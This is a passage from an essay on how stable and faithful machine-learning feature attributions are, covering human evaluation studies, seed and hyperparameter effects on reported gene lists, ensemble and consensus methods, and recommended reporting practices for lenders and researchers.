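| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Adversarial training raised the students' trust by one point. The input gradient's measured faithfulness improved only a little on CIFAR-10 and not at all on Fashion-MNIST, so on Fashion-MNIST the extra trust did not reflect any measured gain. The adversarially trained networks were also about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets. The students may still have been right to trust the classifications they saw, since those could all have been correct.

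The raters described the ordinary maps as too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object, which suggests they were judging plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from faithfulness, since an explanation can persuade people without capturing the computations that led to the output. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water instead of the boat, and raters like these would probably rate it poorly.

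Human ratings are a weak check on a measure of faithfulness. Hanxiao Tan asked 21 people to score explanations of a vision transformer and found that Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did well both with the raters and on the sensitivity test. This agreement could mean that the test detects good explanations, or that maps centred on the object tend to score well on both.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether people could tell from heatmaps what a classifier relied on. They trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one that used only the image and one that used only the caption. Sixteen people saw heatmaps and had to say which of the two the classifier used, giving 32 answers for each explainer. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with Integrated Gradients, no better than guessing. With an attribution designed to minimise infidelity,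 they were right 88% of the time. That attribution had an advantage, because it was computed by removing either the image or the caption, which was exactly the distinction people had to make. But although SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, people gave only one more correct answer out of 32 with its cleaner heatmaps.

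## Reporting attributions so that others can reproduce them

Researchers use published lists of important genes to decide which genes to study next. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows that such a list can depend heavily on a tuning choice that papers mention only briefly, if at all.

Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, one for each combination of 100 ridge penalty strengths and 100 random splits of the data. The split and penalty strength completely determine the model. Within a split, explanations therefore differ only because of the penalty and some sampling noise in LIME, which produced the gene-level results below.

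Models at the strong and weak ends of the penalty range differ in average accuracy by 0.21 percentage points and share about two-thirds of their top 50 genes, but they rank some genes very differently. HMGCS2 is in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and for weakly penalised models in none. CCK is in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 splits, and for weakly penalised models in 87.

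Bensmail treats models within one percentage point of each other as equally good, which is a wide margin for models that are wrong only about 1.6% of the time. The 0.21-point difference in accuracy is roughly an eighth of their errors, and the strongly penalised models did better in 96 of the 100 splits. Accuracy therefore gives a slight reason to prefer them, though few researchers would notice it.

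Many genomics papers average the explanations of several models and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this, each with ten of the splits and a grid of ten penalty settings spanning three orders of magnitude, and then moved the centre of the grid. The setting $C$ is the inverse of the penalty strength:

| Centre of the grid ($C$) | $C$ of the model closest to the reported list | Recovery of 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties | Recovery of 4 genes specific to weak penalties |
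|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

Across 350 simulated researchers, the centre of the grid had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the $C$ of the closest model. With the centre at 0.316, seven of the ten settings give weakly penalised models and only one gives a model from the most strongly penalised group, so the other models outweigh it. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports from this grid. Moving the centre from 0.01 to 10 changed average accuracy by 0.06 points, but on average it preserved only 2.4 of the ten genes that a researcher would investigate first after setting aside 25 that all the models share.

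Bensmail also rebuilt a published workflow that predicts whether tumours resist radiation, using 22,835 genes in 915 samples, and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The top-50 gene list averaged over these refits, which is not the originally published list, shared only 23 genes with the list from the closest refit, and none of its genes made the top 50 in all 20 refits. The disagreement came from the refitted models, not from which patients were explained. Top-50 lists from two refits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.11 on the same 40 patients, compared with 0.89 for lists from one refit on two separate groups of 40.

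### Averaging over refits

If single refits disagree, one remedy is to combine many of them. Black and colleagues found that retrained credit models shared few of their top features, and proposed selective ensembles. A selective ensemble returns the class that most of its networks vote for, or abstains if the vote is too close to pass a statistical test at the 5% level. Even a unanimous vote of five networks fails this test, because five fair coin flips all land the same way with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%. With ten networks, the vote passes if at least nine agree.

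No two selective ensembles of ten networks gave different labels for the same case, but they abstained on 29% of cases in German Credit and on 3% to 6% in the other datasets. The test does not guarantee anything about explanations, but averaging the networks' gradients roughly doubled the agreement between explanations.

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, looked at explanations more closely. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seed. They then measured how often two ensembles gave a person the same top five features with the same signs. Averaging many networks works but is expensive, so they also tried two ways to get more out of each trained network. One adds small random noise to the weights. The other trains a path of equally good networks between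 two endpoints and samples networks along it. These are the results for SmoothGrad, with four trained networks per ensemble:

| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Plain average of four | Four, with noise and paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German Credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Adult Income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |

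The improvement is large, but on the two tables with the most columns, another ensemble would still give most people a different set of five reasons. Larger ensembles make the reasons more stable. For input gradients on Give Me Some Credit, the median person's chance of keeping the same five reasons rose from 50% with single networks to 95% with ensembles of 20.

Ley and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters per dataset, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Bensmail's results imply that two teams could each average attributions over enough refits to get stable values and still disagree because they had tuned their models differently.

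### How many models are enough?

*The Attribution Impossibility*, which proves that no ranking can satisfy every good model when good models disagree, proposes a procedure called DASH. It trains at least 25 models, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them, and reports a tie where the order is too uncertain. To decide, it computes

$$Z = \frac{|\bar a_j - \bar a_k|}{s_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

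for features $j$ and $k$, where $\bar a_j$ and $\bar a_k$ are their average scores over $M$ models and $s_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. A value below 1.96 counts as unstable. The recommended workflow runs this test on five models first and trains 25 only if it finds unstable pairs.

The paper states that a pair with $Z$ above 1.96 will reverse in at most about 2.5% of models. That is roughly right for averages of $M$ models but wrong for single models. The gap between the features is $Z/\sqrt M$ standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a pair that just passes the threshold reverses in 19% of single models when $M = 5$ (a gap of 0.88 standard deviations) and in 35% when $M = 25$ (a gap of 0.39). Five models also give a poor estimate of $s_{jk}$, for which the standard correction is to raise the threshold to 2.78. Without it,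 the test would report a difference between truly tied features about 12% of the time.

The number 25 has no special status either. By the paper's own formula, keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% takes

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ its standard deviation between models. Twenty-five is enough if the gap is at least a third of a standard deviation. A gap of a tenth needs 271 models, and for two features that are equally important on average, no number will settle the order.

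On artificial data, reversals fell below 1% with ensembles of 25 models. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, the least stable pair still reversed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, down from 44.8% with one. The paper reports no reversals with 50, but only 50 models were available, so every ensemble of 50 was identical. The test for ties is therefore the more valuable part of the procedure, and researchers can choose the number of models based on the size of the differences between attributions that matter to them.

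### Which model an average explains

Suppose two loan models score four features as follows:

| | Savings | Income | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second model | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the average, savings and debt are the two main reasons, a combination that neither model uses. Bensmail objects to averaged lists for this reason. For 43 of the 50 simulated researchers who used the standard grid, the reported list combined genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any of the 100 models used to produce it.

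Averaging two models' SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores gives the exact scores of a third model whose output is the average of theirs, because both methods are linear in the model. Savings and debt are therefore the right reasons if the bank makes its decisions with that combined model, but not if it uses the first model, since debt then played no part in the decision.

This equivalence breaks easily. Bensmail's simulated researchers rescale each explanation before averaging, so the result no longer matches any simple combination of the models. DASH averages absolute values, so a feature that scores 0.4 in one model and −0.4 in another gets 0.4, although it has no effect in the combined model. The selective ensembles of Black and colleagues decide by counting votes, whereas the average gradient is the gradient of an ensemble that averages scores.

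Averaging attributions over refits can still be useful for studying the data or the training procedure, for example to find which features a model trained this way tends to rely on. That may be all a biologist wants to know. Bensmail accepts averaging for such purposes and objects only when a paper doesn't disclose how the averaging was done.

Choosing features that recur across models has a different drawback, since it can exclude features specific to a few settings. When the simulated researchers kept only genes that appeared in the top 50 of at least 70% of their models, they got lists of 24 genes, and at least one model had all 24 in its top 50. But the lists included none of the 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties. Those penalties made up only one in ten grid settings, so the genes couldn't reach 70% unless models with weaker penalties used them too.

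### Reporting only what good models agree on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose reporting a comparison between two features only if it holds in every good model. In their first example, five networks learn a function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles, $x_3$ matters less and $x_4$ has no effect. For an input where all four features have the same value, $x_2$ scores higher than $x_1$ in four networks and lower in the fifth, which has the second-lowest test error. Averaging the scores spuriously puts $x_2$ first. The consensus across the five networks leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unordered, places both above $x_3$, and drops $x_4$ because the sign of its score differs between networks.

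Five networks are only a sample, so the full method considers every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance. For linear regression, this has an exact solution. Let $w^*$ be the best-fitting weights, $\epsilon$ the extra loss allowed, and $A$ the correlation matrix of the standardised features. Any weighted sum $c\cdot w$ of the weights then ranges over

$$c\cdot w^* \;\pm\; \sqrt{\epsilon\; c^\top A^{-1}c}$$

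among the good models. Take an applicant one standard deviation above average in both income and savings, whose scores are simply the weights, say 0.5 and 0.3. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and uncorrelated features, the difference of 0.2 can vary by 0.14, so all good models agree that income matters more. If the correlation is 0.95, it can vary by 0.63 and the agreement disappears. Savings would drop out of the explanation altogether, because its own score could be negative.

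Unlike an average, a consensus statement always holds for the model the bank actually uses, as long as that model is within the tolerance. If every good model ranks income above savings, so does the bank's. Laberge and colleagues prove that the order also holds in any average of the models. But a consensus statement leaves out anything peculiar to the bank's model, which may include the real reason for a decision.

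The tolerance is also a new setting to choose. With a wider tolerance, more models count as good and fewer statements hold across all of them. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting this trade-off and picking a point after which the number of statements levels off. They used the method to explain the price of the cheapest house in a dataset of 1,446. In all the good models, the quality of its materials and its small ground floor mattered most. The models differed on whether having no garage lowered the price, so the explanation left the garage out. This fairly informative result came after the researchers had removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair, and such pairs are the most likely to cause disagreement. The method currently covers additive and kernel regression and random forests, but not neural networks.

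### Ranges and distributions of importance

Researchers can also report how much a feature's importance varies among well-performing models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduced model class reliance, the interval from the lowest to the highest importance that a feature has across these models. If the interval includes zero, at least one of the models can do without the feature.

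This interval can change a lot from one sample of the data to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a 124-case dataset 500 times, and the number of good models ranged from ten to more than 10,000. For one feature, the interval was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that the feature is dispensable, and 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that it is essential.

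Their alternative is a full distribution. For each resample $b$, they find the set $R_b$ of all good models and calculate the share that give feature $j$ an importance of at most $k$. They then average this share over the resamples:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb E_b\left[\frac{\#\{f\in R_b : \phi_j(f)\le k\}}{\#R_b}\right]$$

where $\phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. With 738 resamples, the estimate for any given $k$ is within 0.05 of its limit with 95% confidence.

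Donnelly and colleagues used this to look for genes that predict how much HIV RNA a cell contains. The top gene, LINC00486, had an importance above zero with a probability of 78.4%, so most good models use it. They conclude that good models need the gene, but their other result contradicts this. In 96.2% of resamples, the interval from the lowest to the highest importance included zero, so at least one good model didn't benefit from the gene.

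The distribution also weights every good model equally, so a large family of nearly identical decision trees can dominate it. The method works only when all the good models can be listed, which so far limits it to sparse decision trees, linear models and their close relatives. Like DASH, it describes the data and the type of model and can't explain an individual decision.

### What fixing the seed achieves

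Many papers deal with randomness by fixing the seed and publishing it. This lets others rerun the code and check the result, but it doesn't make the result less arbitrary. When a table lists income in both euros and dollars, the seed can determine which column ranks higher. If a bank fixes a seed that favours euros, every rerun will reproduce that baseless ranking.

Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, distinguish between deliberate, conventional and arbitrary choices by developers. The seed is arbitrary in their sense because nobody can predict its effect before training. So is a choice between learning rates of 0.008, 0.01 and 0.012. Removing randomness doesn't remove such choices. The seed had no influence on Bensmail's logistic regressions, but the reported genes still depended on where the hyperparameter grid was placed.

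A fixed seed can hide selective reporting. If someone tries 20 seeds and publishes the one with the most convenient explanation, the result will still be repeatable. Readers can detect the selection only by changing the seed.

### What to report

The evidence on explainers, training and refits suggests a short list of things to state alongside an attribution:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
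| Whether the scores describe one deployed model or a group of models | An averaged list can name features that the deployed model ignores |
| The explainer, its software version and all its settings, including the baseline or background data and whether it explains a logit or a probability | These settings can change what the scores estimate |
| The number of explainer reruns and how much the scores varied | Rerunning SHAP with new background cases can change an applicant's main reasons |
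| The training grid, and how the final model or average came from it | The centre of the grid largely determined which genes Bensmail's simulated researchers reported |
| The number of refits and what changed between them | New seeds, new data and new hyperparameters can have very different effects |
| Agreement between refits, with the length of the list and the level expected by chance | The same percentage can be impressive for a wide table and meaningless for a narrow one |

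The number of refits limits what anyone can conclude from them. If two features keep the same order in all five refits, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 20 refits with no reversal, the upper limit is 14%.

A comparison with chance is necessary but can also flatter a bad result. In the radiation study, two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. Two random lists from 22,835 genes would share 0.1, so the agreement was about 80 times the chance level, and yet more than four-fifths of each list was different. A report should therefore give both the raw overlap and the chance level. For averaged lists, Bensmail recommends also stating the largest share of the list that any single fitted model contains. This was 82% for the standard penalty grid and 46% for the radiation study. (Bensmail has filed patent applications for the framework that performs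 these checks, but the share itself is easy to compute.)

A bank might write, "We computed attributions using Kernel SHAP with 1,600 background cases and reran it five times. Across 20 models retrained with new seeds, two models' top three features for the same applicant, out of 15, had 2.4 in common on average, compared with 0.6 expected by chance." When correlated features keep swapping ranks, *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests reporting the group's total attribution and describing its members as interchangeable. For example, if income is recorded in two currencies, the total for the two features is the same whatever the seed.

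Retraining is sometimes too expensive. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) give the example of a recruitment company whose models assess video interviews. Its developers could still rerun the explainer on the one model they have and report that they trained it only once.

### People who are owed reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected loan applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* warns that training randomness can determine which reasons the notice lists. If income ranks first in half of all retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio ranks first in the other half, the seed determines which one the applicant reads about. The paper recommends the DASH average as a defensible explanation for regulators. This average is hard to accept in a notice to an applicant unless the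 ensemble itself makes the decisions, because the applicant is asking about one decision by one model, and an average over 25 others may give a reason that played no part in that decision.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. Article 13 covers what the provider of such a system tells the organisation that uses it, including known circumstances that may create risks. The paper counts unstable rankings among those circumstances, but this is its own interpretation, not a court's or regulator's. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so whether they bind a particular lender depends on the system and the date.

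Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues point out that retraining a model can make the advice in an explanation useless even if the data haven't changed. They also argue that arbitrary model choices could count as hiring discrimination under Canadian law if they affect a protected group more than others. To help loan applicants decide what to change, a lender could report how often each reason still appeared after retraining. An applicant has stronger grounds for looking for a better-paid job if low income was a reason in 19 of 20 models than if it was a reason in only 11.
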